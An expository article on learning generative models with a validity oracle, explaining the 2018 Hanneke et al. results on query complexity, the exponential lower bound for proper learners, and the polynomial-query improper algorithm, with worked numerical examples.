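# Learning to generate valid outputs by querying a validity oracle: query costs and computational limits

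## Why a well-fitted model produces invalid outputs, and what a validity oracle is

Generative models produce new text, code, images or other outputs by drawing from a probability distribution. Ordinary training gives the learning algorithm, or learner, only a set of real examples. In learning with a validity oracle, the learner can also submit any output to the oracle, which answers yes or no to whether it is valid. Each submission is called a validity query. The oracle could be a compiler that accepts or rejects programs, or a person who judges whether sentences are grammatical.

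Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) formalized this kind of training in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*. They started from the problem that a model trained only on real examples may fit them as well as any model of its type can and still generate mostly nonsense, because the type is too simple for the data. They call this cause "model error".

Whoever supplies the oracle decides what counts as valid. The 2018 paper reproduces text from a neural network that Andrej Karpathy had trained on Wikipedia's source code. The text includes links to articles titled "Vatican Oriolean Diet" and "Style Mark Romanians", which do not exist. An oracle could accept these links if the goal is to generate plausible link text, or reject them if the links have to work. The theory requires only a fixed division of all possible outputs into valid and invalid.

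### How a good fit produces invalid outputs

Developers usually fit a generative model by maximum likelihood or a closely related method. They start with a model class Q, which is a set of probability distributions, such as all those that a network of a given size can express. Maximum likelihood picks the distribution in Q that gives the training examples the highest probability. The examples come from a true data distribution p, which the learner does not know.

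This rule contains no term for invalid outputs. It penalizes them only indirectly, because any probability the model gives them is taken from the real examples. If Q contains p, this indirect penalty is enough, given enough data. If it does not, the best-fitting model can cover the real data only by also giving probability to many other outputs, including invalid ones.

The trigram model, which was widely used in language modelling for decades, is an example. It gives each word a probability that depends on the two words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *N-gram Language Models* how to fit one by counting how often each three-word sequence occurs in a body of text and dividing by the count of its first two words. These ratios are the maximum-likelihood estimates. They trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured perplexity (roughly, the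 number of equally likely words the model is choosing from at each step) on 1.5 million words of unseen text. A model without any context scored 962, a model with one word of context scored 170, and the trigram model scored 109, the best fit of the three. Yet a sentence sampled from a trigram model of the same newspaper ends "rates of interest stores as Mexico and Brazil on market conditions".

More data would not fix this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why with a small example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The two openings are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both openings. If it gives "her" probability a and "his" probability 1 − a, it is wrong with probability 1 − a on the first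 opening and a on the second, which averages to one half for any a.

The same thing happens with LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, whose compiler rejects a formula with mismatched braces and so can serve as the oracle. Hanneke and colleagues consider a model that writes formulas character by character, with each character depending only on the previous n, so an opening brace further back has no influence on what comes next. Suppose n is 5, half of the data is the formula `{a+b+c}`, and the other half is `a+b+c`. After the five characters `a+b+c`, a closing brace follows in half of the data and the formula ends in the other half, so the fitted model adds a closing brace with probability one half whether or not one is open. A quarter of its outputs are then `{a+b+c` and another quarter `a+b+c}`, and neither compiles. Some models in the same class always produce valid formulas.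 One of them, in the 2018 paper, closes every brace within n characters and never nests braces, so it can't produce the long or nested formulas that the data may contain.

A third example from the paper is geometric. Outputs are points in the plane, p is uniform over the valid region, and Q consists of the uniform distributions over rectangles. A rectangle that leaves out even one training point gives the data set probability zero, so maximum likelihood selects the smallest rectangle that contains all the data. If the valid region is not a rectangle, the selected rectangle can include invalid points, and Hanneke and colleagues remark that most of its outputs may be invalid.

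Whether most outputs are invalid depends on the shape of the valid set. Suppose only the top row and leftmost column of a 10 by 10 grid are valid, which makes 19 valid cells. The smallest rectangle containing them is the whole grid, and 81% of the outputs generated from it are invalid. The top row alone is also a rectangle, and it generates only valid outputs, but it covers just 10 of the 19 valid cells.

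### Loss and invalidity

The 2018 model scores a distribution q on two measures. Invalidity, Inv(q), is the probability that an output drawn from q is invalid: 0.81 for the whole grid, 0 for the top row. Loss is how badly q covers the real data:

Loss(q) = E_{x∼p}[L(q(x))]

The model's loss is the average of a penalty L over real examples x drawn from p. The penalty falls as q(x), the probability the model gives x, rises, and it lies between 0 and a bound M. The standard choice is the capped log-loss, min(M, log 1/q(x)), with the natural logarithm.

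Without the cap, a single real example to which the model gives probability zero makes the loss infinite. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same problem with perplexity, which involves dividing by zero in that case. With the cap, a model that leaves out an outlier incurs a loss of M on that example. The cap also lets the learner estimate the loss reliably from a moderate number of samples, which it can't do with an unbounded loss.

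For the grid, with M set at 10, simple arithmetic gives these values:

| Model | Loss | Invalidity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats five distinct training examples | 7.79 | 0 |
| Whole grid (smallest rectangle around the valid cells) | 4.61 | 0.81 |
| Top row only | 5.95 | 0 |
| True distribution p | 2.94 | 0 |

A low rate of invalid outputs is not a useful goal by itself. If the training examples are all valid, a model that returns them at random never produces an invalid output, but it has learned nothing beyond them. Hanneke and colleagues dismiss this as overfitting. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that a language model of this kind does not err but fails at the basic job of estimating the distribution of text. Real models can also tend toward copying their training data. Jurafsky and Martin fitted a model with three words of context to the works of Shakespeare, and it generated "It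 cannot be but so", which appears in *King John*.

Low loss alone fails for the opposite reason. The whole grid has the lowest loss of any rectangle, but most of it is invalid. In an example from the 2018 paper, a collection consists partly of poems by four-year-olds and partly of articles from the *Annals of Mathematics*. A network trained on it might imitate the style of the articles without producing correct proofs, and nothing in the collection, which contains only valid examples, would show that the imitations are wrong. If invalid outputs were penalized heavily, the better model might be one that writes only children's poems. The learner can find that out only from negative feedback.

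### The learning task

The learner has two kinds of access. It can draw random examples from p, all of them valid by assumption, and it can query the oracle about any output, including outputs that never occur in the data. (If the raw data contain invalid examples, the learner can remove them first, at one query each.) It must then return a distribution q̂ such that

Loss(q̂) ≤ Loss(q\*) + ε1 and Inv(q̂) ≤ ε2.

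The benchmark q\* is the lowest-loss model in Q among those with zero invalidity, and Q is assumed to contain at least one such model. ε1 is the allowed loss in excess of q\*'s, and ε2 is the allowed invalidity. On the grid, q\* is the top row or, equally good, the left column. With ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 0.01, the learner must return a distribution with a loss of at most 6.05 and at most one invalid output in a hundred. The learner cannot guarantee ε2 = 0, because no finite number of queries can rule out an invalid output that q̂ generates extremely rarely.

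The comparison is with q\* rather than p because p may not lie in Q. A guarantee of this form, which does not assume that p lies in Q, is called agnostic, and the case where p does lie in Q is called realizable. If the valid cells of the grid filled a rectangle and p were uniform over it, the smallest rectangle around the data would lie inside the valid region, and the learner would need no queries. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, think the realizable case is arguably closer to current practice because today's model classes are very rich. That may be so, but a rich class does not make up for too little data, and Kalai and colleagues derive a formal link between generation and classification which implies that models fitted to error-free text should still make errors.

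A proper learner must output a member of Q, which on the grid means a single rectangle. An improper learner may output any distribution, such as one that generates from the top row or the left column with equal probability. This mixture is always valid, and its loss is 2.96, about half that of q\*.

Sample complexity is the number of random valid examples from p that suffice for the guarantee, and query complexity is the number of validity queries that suffice. A learner that needs 10,000 newspaper sentences and 500 human judgements has a sample complexity of 10,000 and a query complexity of 500. Rittler and Chaudhuri explain why the two are worth separating: samples are often easy to get, while a validity check may need a human. Hanneke and colleagues ask that both numbers grow at most polynomially in M, 1/ε1, 1/ε2 and a measure of how complex Q is. For a finite class, that measure is the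 logarithm of the number of models, which is about 8 for the grid's 3,025 rectangles.

For infinite classes the VC dimension takes the logarithm's place. It is the size of the largest set of points that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4: with four points arranged in a diamond, some rectangle picks out each possible subset, and no arrangement of five points allows this. The rules that matter here are the supports of the models. The support of a model is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability, so the support of the top-row model is ten cells. (The losses need a companion measure, the fat-shattering dimension, which plays the same part for functions with numerical values.)

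Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model in Q with the lowest loss on the available examples. With plenty of data from the grid and M set to 10, ERM returns the whole grid. The polynomial-query algorithm of 2018 assumes a more capable optimisation routine, which takes valid examples and known invalid points and returns the lowest-loss model in Q whose support contains none of the invalid points. Suppose a query has shown that the cell in the second row and second column is invalid. Every rectangle that extends along both the top row and the left column contains that cell, so the routine returns a rectangle that extends along only one of them.

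Hanneke and colleagues also study a relaxed task, partial validity, in which the comparison model's outputs may be invalid with probability up to α. For example, allowing one ungrammatical sentence in fifty means setting α = 0.02. The learner then has to match the best model that meets this looser standard, and its own outputs may be invalid with probability up to α + ε2.

Total variation distance and breadth also describe how close a model comes to the truth. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0.81 between the whole-grid model and p, because the probability of a valid output is 0.19 under the model and 1 under p. A model's invalidity cannot exceed its total variation distance from p, because invalid outputs have probability 0 under p. Breadth is how much of the set of valid outputs a generator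 can produce. For the top row, it is 10 of the 19 valid cells.

### Filtering outputs at deployment

A simpler plan would be to fit the model by maximum likelihood, then use the oracle to check every output at the time of use and discard the invalid ones. This works very well on the two measures, because discarding invalid outputs raises the probability of every valid output by the same factor, so invalidity drops to zero and the loss cannot go up. On the grid, filtering turns the whole-grid model into p.

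Filtering requires the oracle to be available whenever the model is used. *Learning from Positive Examples*, a set of lecture slides by Tzamos, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, assumes an oracle that can check examples "during training". A crowd worker hired to judge sentences for a training run will not be available to check outputs for every later user. Filtering also uses queries for as long as the model is in use. If a fraction v of a model's outputs is valid, the model needs 1/v draws on average for each accepted output, and each draw requires a query. For the whole grid, v is 0.19, so each accepted output takes a little over five draws on average.

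Filtering can take many draws when outputs are long. If each line of a program is valid with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a program of 100 lines is valid with probability 0.006, and the filter needs about 170 draws to find a valid one. Independence is a simplification, though Hanneke and colleagues did observe that longer strings from the neural networks of their day were unlikely to be valid. Filtering is sensible when the oracle is a fast compiler and v is not far below 1. A learner that solves the task above queries the oracle only while learning, and the model then runs without it.

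### The cost of checking a finished model

Finding out whether a given model is valid enough takes few queries. Draw m outputs from it and query each. If the model's invalidity is greater than ε2, the chance that all m come back valid is below (1 − ε2)^m, which is at most e^(−ε2·m). To push this chance down to δ, it suffices to take

m = (1/ε2) · log(1/δ).

For ε2 = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 300. If 300 outputs are all valid, we can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the model's outputs are invalid, no matter how large or complicated the model is. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises the number to about 3,000. A model with a true invalidity rate of 0.9%, just within the 1% limit, passes the 300-output test only about 7% of the time, so a learner needs an invalidity rate well below ε2 to pass reliably.

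The loss is also easy to estimate, using a number of fresh samples that grows as 1/ε1². Hanneke and colleagues therefore need only an algorithm that succeeds with constant probability, such as 3/4. They can run it about log(1/δ) times, apply both checks to each result and keep a good one.

Finding a model that will pass takes far more queries than checking one. For the rectangles, Tzamos describes a direct search that draws many samples from p, forms the bounding box of every group of four points, and queries outputs from each box to estimate how valid it is. Four points are enough because a rectangle has four sides, and shrinking q\* until each side touches a sample loses none of the data it covers. If ε stands for both tolerances, the search needs on the order of 1/ε² samples and 1/ε⁵ queries. At ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 queries, ignoring constants, while checking one finished box to the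 same tolerance takes about 30. For boxes in d dimensions, the exponent in the query count rises to 2d + 1, and Hanneke and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to its model class cannot in general avoid this kind of exponential growth.

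## 2018: a learner confined to its model class can need exponentially many queries

Hanneke and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries a proper learner needs to find a good box in d dimensions. Outputs are points with d whole-number coordinates, each from 0 to Δ − 1. A box gives every coordinate a range of allowed values, and the model class Q consists of the uniform distributions over boxes.

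### Searching through candidate boxes

The learner first draws P samples from p, where P is on the order of dM²/ε1². Boxes in d dimensions have VC dimension 2d, so this many samples are enough to estimate the share of the real data in each box to within ε1/(2M), for all boxes at once. A model in Q gives every point in its box the same probability and every other point zero, so its loss depends on p only through the share of the real data in its box, and the learner can estimate that loss to within ε1/2.

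As with rectangles, pushing each side of q\*'s box inward until it meets a sample keeps the same samples in the box. The smaller box is still entirely valid and gives each of its points a higher probability, so its loss on the samples is no higher. It is therefore enough to look at boxes with a sample on each of their 2d sides, and there are at most P^(2d) of these.

From each candidate, the learner draws about (1/ε2) · log(P^(2d)) outputs and queries them all. This is the usual check of a finished model, with δ set as low as 1/P^(2d) so that no bad candidate passes by luck. Finally, the learner discards every candidate that produced an invalid output and returns the one with the lowest loss among the rest. The total is

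(1/ε2) · (dM/ε1)^O(d) queries,

where O(d) stands for at most a constant times d. For any fixed d this is a polynomial in M, 1/ε1 and 1/ε2, but it grows exponentially with d. With M = 1, ε1 = 0.1 and constants ignored, two dimensions take 200 samples and give 1.6 billion candidates. Ten dimensions take only 1,000 samples but give 10^60 candidates.

Tzamos gives a figure of 1/ε⁵ queries for rectangles, far fewer than this count implies. One way to reach that figure is to build the boxes from only about 1/ε samples and use the rest to estimate the loss. Moving a side inward then excludes roughly a fraction ε of the data, which is within the tolerance.

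### The lower bound

Hanneke and colleagues show that no proper learner can avoid the exponential growth, even when Δ = 2 and every coordinate is 0 or 1. In this case, a box fixes some coordinates and leaves the others free, so there are 3^d boxes. The complexity of Q, measured by the logarithm of its size, is therefore about 1.1d, and a query count exponential in d is also exponential in the complexity of Q.

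Their theorem concerns a proper learner that, with probability at least 3/4, returns a box with invalidity at most 1/4 and a loss at most 1/(2d) above that of q\*. Such a learner needs 2^Ω(d) queries in the worst case, where Ω(d) stands for at least a constant times d. The proof constructs a single family of hard problems:

- The data distribution p is uniform over the d unit vectors, which are the points with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.
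- A hidden set y contains d/3 of the d coordinates.
- A point is valid if it has fewer than d/6 ones, or if all its ones are at coordinates in y. Every other point is invalid.
- The loss is 1 for a real example that the model can't generate and 0 for one that it can, so M = 1.

With d = 60, for example, y contains 20 coordinates. Every point with at most nine ones is valid, and a point with ten or more is valid only if all its ones are in y.

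The best valid model is the box of y, which leaves the coordinates in y free and fixes the others at 0. It contains a third of the unit vectors, so its loss is 2/3. No valid box has a lower loss, because a box with more than d/3 free coordinates contains a point with more than d/3 ones, and those ones cannot all lie in y.

The learner has to return exactly this box. A box that contains two or more unit vectors must allow 0 at every coordinate, so it is the box of some set y′ of free coordinates. The loss changes in steps of 1/d, and the learner's loss may exceed 2/3 by only half a step, so y′ must have at least d/3 coordinates. Suppose one of them, j, is not in y. Half of the outputs drawn from the box have a 1 at j. More than half of those have at least d/6 ones, since each of the d/3 or more free coordinates is 1 half the time. All of these outputs are invalid, so the invalidity is above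 1/4. Hence y′ has no coordinates outside y, and since it has at least d/3 coordinates, y′ = y.

The learner therefore has to find y. The samples are unit vectors whatever y is, so they provide no information about y, however many the learner draws. Queries on points with fewer than d/6 ones always return "valid", and queries on points with more than d/3 ones always return "invalid". Only queries on points between these limits can provide information about y.

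To limit what those queries reveal, the proof restricts y to a list of candidates, any two of which share fewer than d/6 coordinates. If a point has at least d/6 ones, at most one candidate can contain them all, so an "invalid" answer eliminates at most one candidate. If y is chosen at random from the list, k queries and a final guess find it with probability at most (k + 1) divided by the length of the list. To succeed with probability 3/4, the learner needs about three quarters as many queries as there are candidates.

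Hanneke and colleagues show that a long list exists by choosing the candidates at random. A given coordinate belongs to both of two random candidates with probability 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9, so two candidates share d/9 coordinates on average. By the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for how often a sum strays far from its mean, the probability that they share at least d/6, one and a half times the average, is at most e^(−d/108). A list of e^(d/216) candidates has fewer than e^(d/108)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with this much overlap is below 1/2. Some choice of the list therefore has no such pair.

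### How large the bound is

For d = 2,160, the list has e^10 candidates, or about 22,000, and the learner needs about 16,500 queries. The bound quickly becomes useless with fewer dimensions. At d = 1,000 the list has about 100 candidates, and at d = 216 the formula gives e, which is less than three. The proof establishes exponential growth, but for a box with 50 or 200 dimensions it doesn't rule out a learner that needs only a few queries.

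The constant is small because of how the proof counts, and the problem is much harder than that bound shows. A direct count, which is not in the 2018 paper, lets y be any set of d/3 coordinates, with all such sets equally likely. The probability that y contains d/6 particular coordinates is at most (1/3)^(d/6). A query on a point with at least d/6 ones therefore returns "valid" with at most that probability, and until one does, the learner has ruled out only a tiny share of the possible sets. To succeed with probability 3/4, it needs about three quarters of 3^(d/6) queries, which is about 44,000 at d = 60. A learner that queries random points with ten ones takes longer, needing about 408,000 queries on average before all ten ones fall inside y. It can then finish with one query for each of the other 50 coordinates.

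Rittler and Chaudhuri state the bound differently, as 2^Ω(1/ε1) queries regardless of the number of samples. The two forms agree because the proof sets ε1 = 1/(2d), so d = 1/(2ε1). The learning task requires the query count to be polynomial in 1/ε1, and their version shows directly that it is not.

The difficulty could come from the dimension or from the very tight tolerance, and in the problem as constructed the tolerance matters a great deal. With d = 60, the learner may exceed the best loss by only 1/120. If the allowed excess were 0.07, the learner could leave any 16 coordinates free without making any queries. Only 23% of its outputs would then have ten or more ones, so the invalidity would stay below 1/4.

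A small change to the construction rules this out. Suppose points are valid regardless of y only if they have fewer than d/12 ones, and take d = 120 and ε1 = 0.1. The learner must now leave at least 28 coordinates free, and nearly all outputs of such a box have ten or more ones, so their validity depends on y. A single free coordinate outside y would make almost half of the outputs invalid, so all the free coordinates must lie in y. The direct count again gives about 44,000 queries. For boxes, the number of queries therefore grows exponentially with d even at a fixed tolerance.

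### The hidden-item example

Hanneke and colleagues call this a "needle in a haystack" phenomenon and give a simpler example. Each model q_i in the class outputs 0 half the time and item i the other half. The true distribution p always outputs 0. The only valid outputs are 0 and one other item, i\*.

Every model except q_i\* has an invalidity of 1/2, so a proper learner has to find i\*. The samples provide no information about i\* because they are all 0, and each query tests only one item. With a million items, the learner needs about 750,000 queries to succeed with probability 3/4, although the logarithm of the class size is only about 14. If there are infinitely many items, no fixed number of queries is enough. The tolerance on the loss makes no difference, because all models in the class have the same loss.

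A learner that may go outside the class can solve the problem immediately by choosing the distribution that always outputs 0. This distribution is valid and fits the data perfectly, with a log-loss of 0. Every model in the class has a log-loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

The box problem is just as easy for an improper learner. For each unit vector in the samples, the learner takes the box that leaves only that coordinate free, and it generates from a random one of these boxes. No output has more than one 1, so all of them are valid (for d above 6). Once the samples have included every unit vector, the loss is 0, compared with 2/3 for the best single box. In both examples the learner can already generate valid outputs that cover the data, but it can need exponentially many queries to find a single member of Q that does the same.

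### What the bound leaves open

The lower bound holds even for a learner with unlimited computing time, because nothing it can observe except the query answers depends on y. Needing only a few queries would not make learning fast, because choosing the best box is NP-hard in general. The bound applies only to proper learners. For improper learners, the same paper gives an algorithm that needs only polynomially many queries for any finite class.

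It is also a worst-case result. In the abstract of the February 2018 preprint, Hanneke and colleagues wrote that proper learning "often requires" exponentially many queries. They changed this to "may require" in the published version, and the theorem supports only the weaker wording. Rittler and Chaudhuri attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between the model class and the data, and the mismatch here is extreme. With d = 60, the box of y contains 2^20 points, about a million, and only 20 of them occur in the data, so even the best valid model almost never generates anything that resembles a real example.

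The result also depends on the choice of loss. The proof uses a loss that depends only on whether a model can generate each real example, however rarely. Under the capped log-loss with M = 10, the box of y at d = 60 would score no better than a model that can't generate the data at all, because it gives each example a probability of 1/2^20, and log(2^20) is 13.9, which is above the cap. The boxes with seven free coordinates would then have the lowest loss, and since all of them are valid, the learner would need no queries. The difficulty returns if the cap rises with the dimension. With M = 60, for example, the box of y is again the best valid model.

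### Why binary classification is different

In binary classification, the learner looks for a rule that predicts a yes-or-no label for each input. Hanneke and colleagues note that random labelled examples are statistically enough to learn such a rule, without any queries. The learner can also be proper and use ERM, which here means choosing the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples.

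*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) reviews how many examples this takes. Let D be the VC dimension of the class, ε the allowed error and δ the allowed probability of failure. In the realizable case, where some rule in the class makes no mistakes, ERM needs on the order of (D · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. In the agnostic case, it needs on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε² to come within ε of the best rule. Boxes in d dimensions have a VC dimension of at most 2d, so doubling d roughly doubles the number of examples, but it squares the 3^(d/6) in the query count for generation.

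The difference arises because errors are averaged over different distributions. A classifier's error rate is averaged over the distribution that supplies its examples. If some kind of input is very rare there, the learner sees few examples of it, but mistakes on it also add little to the error rate. A generative model's invalidity is averaged over the model's own outputs, which may lie in regions that contain no data.

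Wang and Dughmi (2026) give a similar example for classification in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. A membership query returns the correct label of any input the learner chooses, much as a validity query returns whether an output is valid. Among n evenly spaced points on a line, exactly one is positive, and finding it takes on the order of n queries, just as finding the hidden item does. However, a classifier can usually ignore the positive point, because labeling everything negative gives an error rate of only 1/n if all n points are equally likely. In the hidden-item example, every model in the class puts half its probability on a single item, so the learner can't ignore which item is valid.

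Improper learning, where the learner may go outside its class, also helps far less in binary classification. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, explain that in the realizable case any ERM learner needs at most a factor on the order of log(1/ε) more examples than the best improper learner. At ε = 0.01 that logarithm is 4.6. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) reports that in the agnostic case ERM is optimal among all learners, including improper ones. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, found a small exception when the analysis also accounts for τ, the error rate of the best rule in the class. Proper learners then do worse by a factor of √ln(1/τ), or about 2 when τ is 0.01. Wang and Dughmi find that improper learning does not help in the realizable case with membership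 queries.

In the 2018 task, queries are the only source of negative information, whereas research on active learning mostly uses them to reduce the number of labels needed. To locate a threshold on a line to within ε, for example, a learner needs about 1/ε random labelled examples but only about log(1/ε) queries if it uses binary search. For agnostic classification, Hanneke and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman that membership queries do not expand what can be learned from random examples.

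Bousquet and colleagues, however, point to classification problems with infinitely many possible labels that improper learners can solve and proper learners can't, and to a similar gap for classifiers that must withstand adversarial changes to their inputs. Binary classification can also become hard if the learner sees only positive examples and must never accept a negative one. Leslie Valiant studied this task in 1984, with membership queries allowed. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) shows that these queries make more classes learnable. Halfspaces (the sets of points on one side of a flat boundary) in two or more dimensions are not learnable from positive examples alone, but become learnable with a number of queries polynomial in the dimension.

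They also show that some classes of VC dimension 1 cannot be learned with polynomially many queries, even when the learner may return any set. In one such class, either all strings of d bits are positive or all but one are. To cover most of the strings without accepting a negative one, the learner would have to check nearly all 2^d of them. The 2018 task removes this obstacle by allowing invalidity up to ε2. A model that generates all 2^d strings with equal probability has an invalidity of at most 1/2^d and needs no queries.

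## 2018: an algorithm that needs only polynomially many queries

An improper learner could easily solve the box problem and the hidden-item problem, but only because someone had found a safe distribution outside the class for each problem by hand. Hanneke and colleagues' Algorithm 1 finds such a distribution automatically for any finite model class that contains at least one valid model. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

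### The steps

The learner first fixes the number of samples P, the maximum number of rounds R, and the number of queries per round T. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw P samples from p and start an empty list of known invalid points.
2. Call the optimisation routine, which returns the model with the lowest loss on the samples among those whose support contains no point on the list.
3. Generate T outputs from this model and query each one.
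4. If all T outputs are valid, return the model and stop.
5. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and go back to step 2.
6. If R rounds pass without success, pick one of the R rounds at random. Call it round i, and call its model q_i.
7. Return the following distribution: draw an output from q_i and keep it if the model of at least one later round can also generate it. If none can, output a fixed valid point instead.

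Steps 2 to 5 form a loop that proposes a model and tests it. Each failed round rules out at least one model, so the loop must eventually reach a valid one, but this could take almost as many rounds as there are models. In the hidden-item example with a million items, each round might rule out only one item.

Steps 6 and 7 avoid this long search by using the later models, each of which had to exclude all the invalid points found before it. If a later model can generate an output of q_i, that output is therefore unlikely to be invalid. The final distribution usually lies outside Q, which makes the algorithm improper.

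The fixed valid point can be any training example, since all of them are valid. For the partial-validity version of the task, Hanneke and colleagues suggest using a dummy symbol, which in effect means the model gives no answer.

Redrawing from q_i until an output passes the filter, instead of falling back on the fixed point, could break the guarantee. Suppose the filter keeps only 2% of q_i's outputs and half of these are invalid. Then 1% of the final outputs are invalid if the learner uses the fallback, compared with 50% if it redraws.

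### A run by hand

Suppose the data are uniform over four valid outputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that u, v, w and x are invalid outputs. The class has four models, each uniform over its support, and the loss is the capped log-loss with M = 10.

| Model | Support | Loss | Invalidity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, u | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, v, w | 1.79 | 0.33 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, x | 3.54 | 0.25 |
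| D | 1, 2 | 5.35 | 0 |

D is the only valid model, so it is q\*. Suppose R is 3, with enough samples to rank the losses correctly and enough queries to find every invalid output of a model under test. In round 1, the routine returns A and the queries reveal u. In round 2, it returns B and the queries reveal v and w. In round 3, it returns C and the queries reveal x. The loop ends one round before it would have reached D.

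The learner now picks a round at random, with output 1 as the fallback:

- If it picks round 1, it filters A. Outputs 1 to 4 all pass because B can also generate them, and output 1 replaces u. The loss is 1.44.
- If it picks round 2, it filters B, and only C comes later. Outputs 1, 2 and 3 pass, and output 1 replaces 4, v and w. The loss is 3.50.
- If it picks round 3, no later model exists, so output 1 replaces everything. The loss is 7.50.

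All three distributions are completely valid, and the first two have a lower loss than D. With a fourth round, the algorithm would have returned D itself, which meets the guarantee. The third distribution is poor, and the learner picks it with probability 1/3 here, so the theorem uses a much larger R.

In the hidden-item example, unless the routine finds the valid item first, the R rounds produce R models that share only the output 0. Whichever round the learner picks, the filter removes the item, and the fallback is also 0 because 0 is the only training example. The learner therefore returns the distribution that always outputs 0, without finding the valid item.

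### The guarantee

Theorem 3 in the 2018 paper states that with probability at least 3/4, Algorithm 1 returns a distribution q̂ that meets both requirements of the learning task, if the three numbers are on the order of

- P = (M²/ε1²) · log|Q|,
- R = M/ε1,
- T = (R/ε2) · log|Q|.

The number of samples is P. The number of queries is at most R · T, which is on the order of

M² · log|Q| / (ε1² · ε2).

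R appears in this product twice, as the number of rounds and inside T, so the query count grows as the square of M/ε1. The proof treats invalidity and loss separately and shows that each part of the guarantee fails with probability at most 1/8.

### Why the invalidity is small

Take any round i and any model q in the class, and consider the invalid points in q's support. Suppose q_i generates one of these points with probability at least ε2/R. Each of the T queries in round i then has at least that chance of hitting one of them, so the probability that all T miss is at most

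(1 − ε2/R)^T ≤ e^(−T·ε2/R).

With T = (R/ε2) · log(8|Q|R), this probability is at most 1/(8|Q|R). There are R rounds and |Q| models, so the probability of any such miss is at most 1/8.

If no such miss happens, the list contains at least one of q's invalid points after round i, so the routine can't return q in any later round. Therefore, for every model q_j that it does return later, the probability that q_i generates an invalid point that q_j can also generate is below ε2/R.

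The final distribution produces an invalid output only if q_i generates an invalid point and some later model can generate it too. There are fewer than R later models, and each contributes less than ε2/R to the probability of an invalid output, so the total probability is below ε2. The fallback point adds nothing because it is valid.

If the algorithm stops early, the same argument applies with q = q_i. All T outputs were valid, so q_i's invalidity is below ε2/R, far less than the task allows.

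If the learner makes too few queries per round, it can miss invalid outputs. Suppose that in the run worked by hand, C could generate w instead of x, and that the learner found v but missed w in round 2. The routine could then return C in round 3. If the learner picked round 2, the filter would let w through, and a sixth of the final outputs would be invalid.

### Why the loss is small

With probability at least 15/16, the loss the learner measures on P samples is within ε1/4 of the true loss for all models simultaneously. The list of invalid points never rules out q\*, because q\* cannot generate any of them. The routine could therefore have returned q\* in every round, so each model it returns has a measured loss no higher than q\*'s. Its true loss is then at most Loss(q\*) + ε1/2.

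This settles the case in which the algorithm stops early. In the other case, the learner also has to account for real data that the filter removes. If a real example passes the filter, the final distribution gives it at least as much probability as q_i did, so its penalty does not rise. If the filter removes it, its penalty can rise to at most M. Hence

Loss(q̂) ≤ Loss(q_i) + M · (share of the real data that q_i can generate and the filter removes).

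The filter removes a real example from q_i only if q_i can generate it and no later model can. That makes i the last round whose model can generate the example, and there is at most one such round. In the run by hand, the filter removes output 4 only if the learner picks round 2, and it removes outputs 1, 2 and 3 only if the learner picks round 3. (The fallback then puts output 1 back.)

The shares of the data removed by the R possible picks sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/R. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, a random pick removes more than 16/R of the data with probability at most 1/16. Hanneke and colleagues set R = 32M/ε1, which makes M · 16/R equal to ε1/2. The total is then at most Loss(q\*) + ε1.

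### The cost in queries

Suppose M = 10, ε1 = 0.5 and ε2 = 0.01, and the class has 2^100 models, so log|Q| is 69.3. The following figures come from arithmetic on the theorem and its proof and do not appear in the 2018 paper.

The formula M² · log|Q| / (ε1² · ε2) gives about 2.8 million queries, but it leaves out large constants. The proof uses R = 32 · 10/0.5 = 640 rounds. In each round, the queries must be able to detect sets of invalid points that the current model generates with a probability of only 0.01/640, or one in 64,000. This takes T = 64,000 · log(8 · 2^100 · 640), or about 5 million queries per round and about 3.2 billion in total.

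The number of samples is much smaller. The formula gives about 28,000, and a standard bound on averages (Hoeffding's inequality) gives about 233,000 with constants included.

The algorithm uses all 3.2 billion queries only if it never stops early. On the 10 by 10 grid, where only the top row and left column are valid, it would stop in round 2. The first batch of queries would find all 81 invalid cells, leaving only rectangles within the top row or the left column.

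The proof is also looser than necessary. In a change that is not in the paper, the learner could use fresh samples to measure the share of data the filter removes for each round, then pick the round with the smallest share instead of a random one. The shares add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/R. The bound on invalidity holds for every round at once, so the learner can pick any round. With this change, 80 rounds are enough in the example. The learner needs about 100,000 more samples, but the number of queries falls to about 48 million.

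Researchers call a learner statistically efficient if the amount of data it needs is polynomial in the problem's parameters, but that amount can still be very large. If a person takes ten seconds to judge an output and works 2,000 hours a year, 2.8 million queries take about four years, 48 million take 67 years, and 3.2 billion take over 4,000 years. A compiler that checks 1,000 programs a second would finish the 3.2 billion in 37 days. Rittler and Chaudhuri call the number of queries "relatively large", and they later found cases that need far fewer.

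A class of 2^100 models is also small by modern standards. A neural network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000,000 settings, so log|Q| is about 11 million. Even without the constants, the formula then gives more than 400 billion queries.

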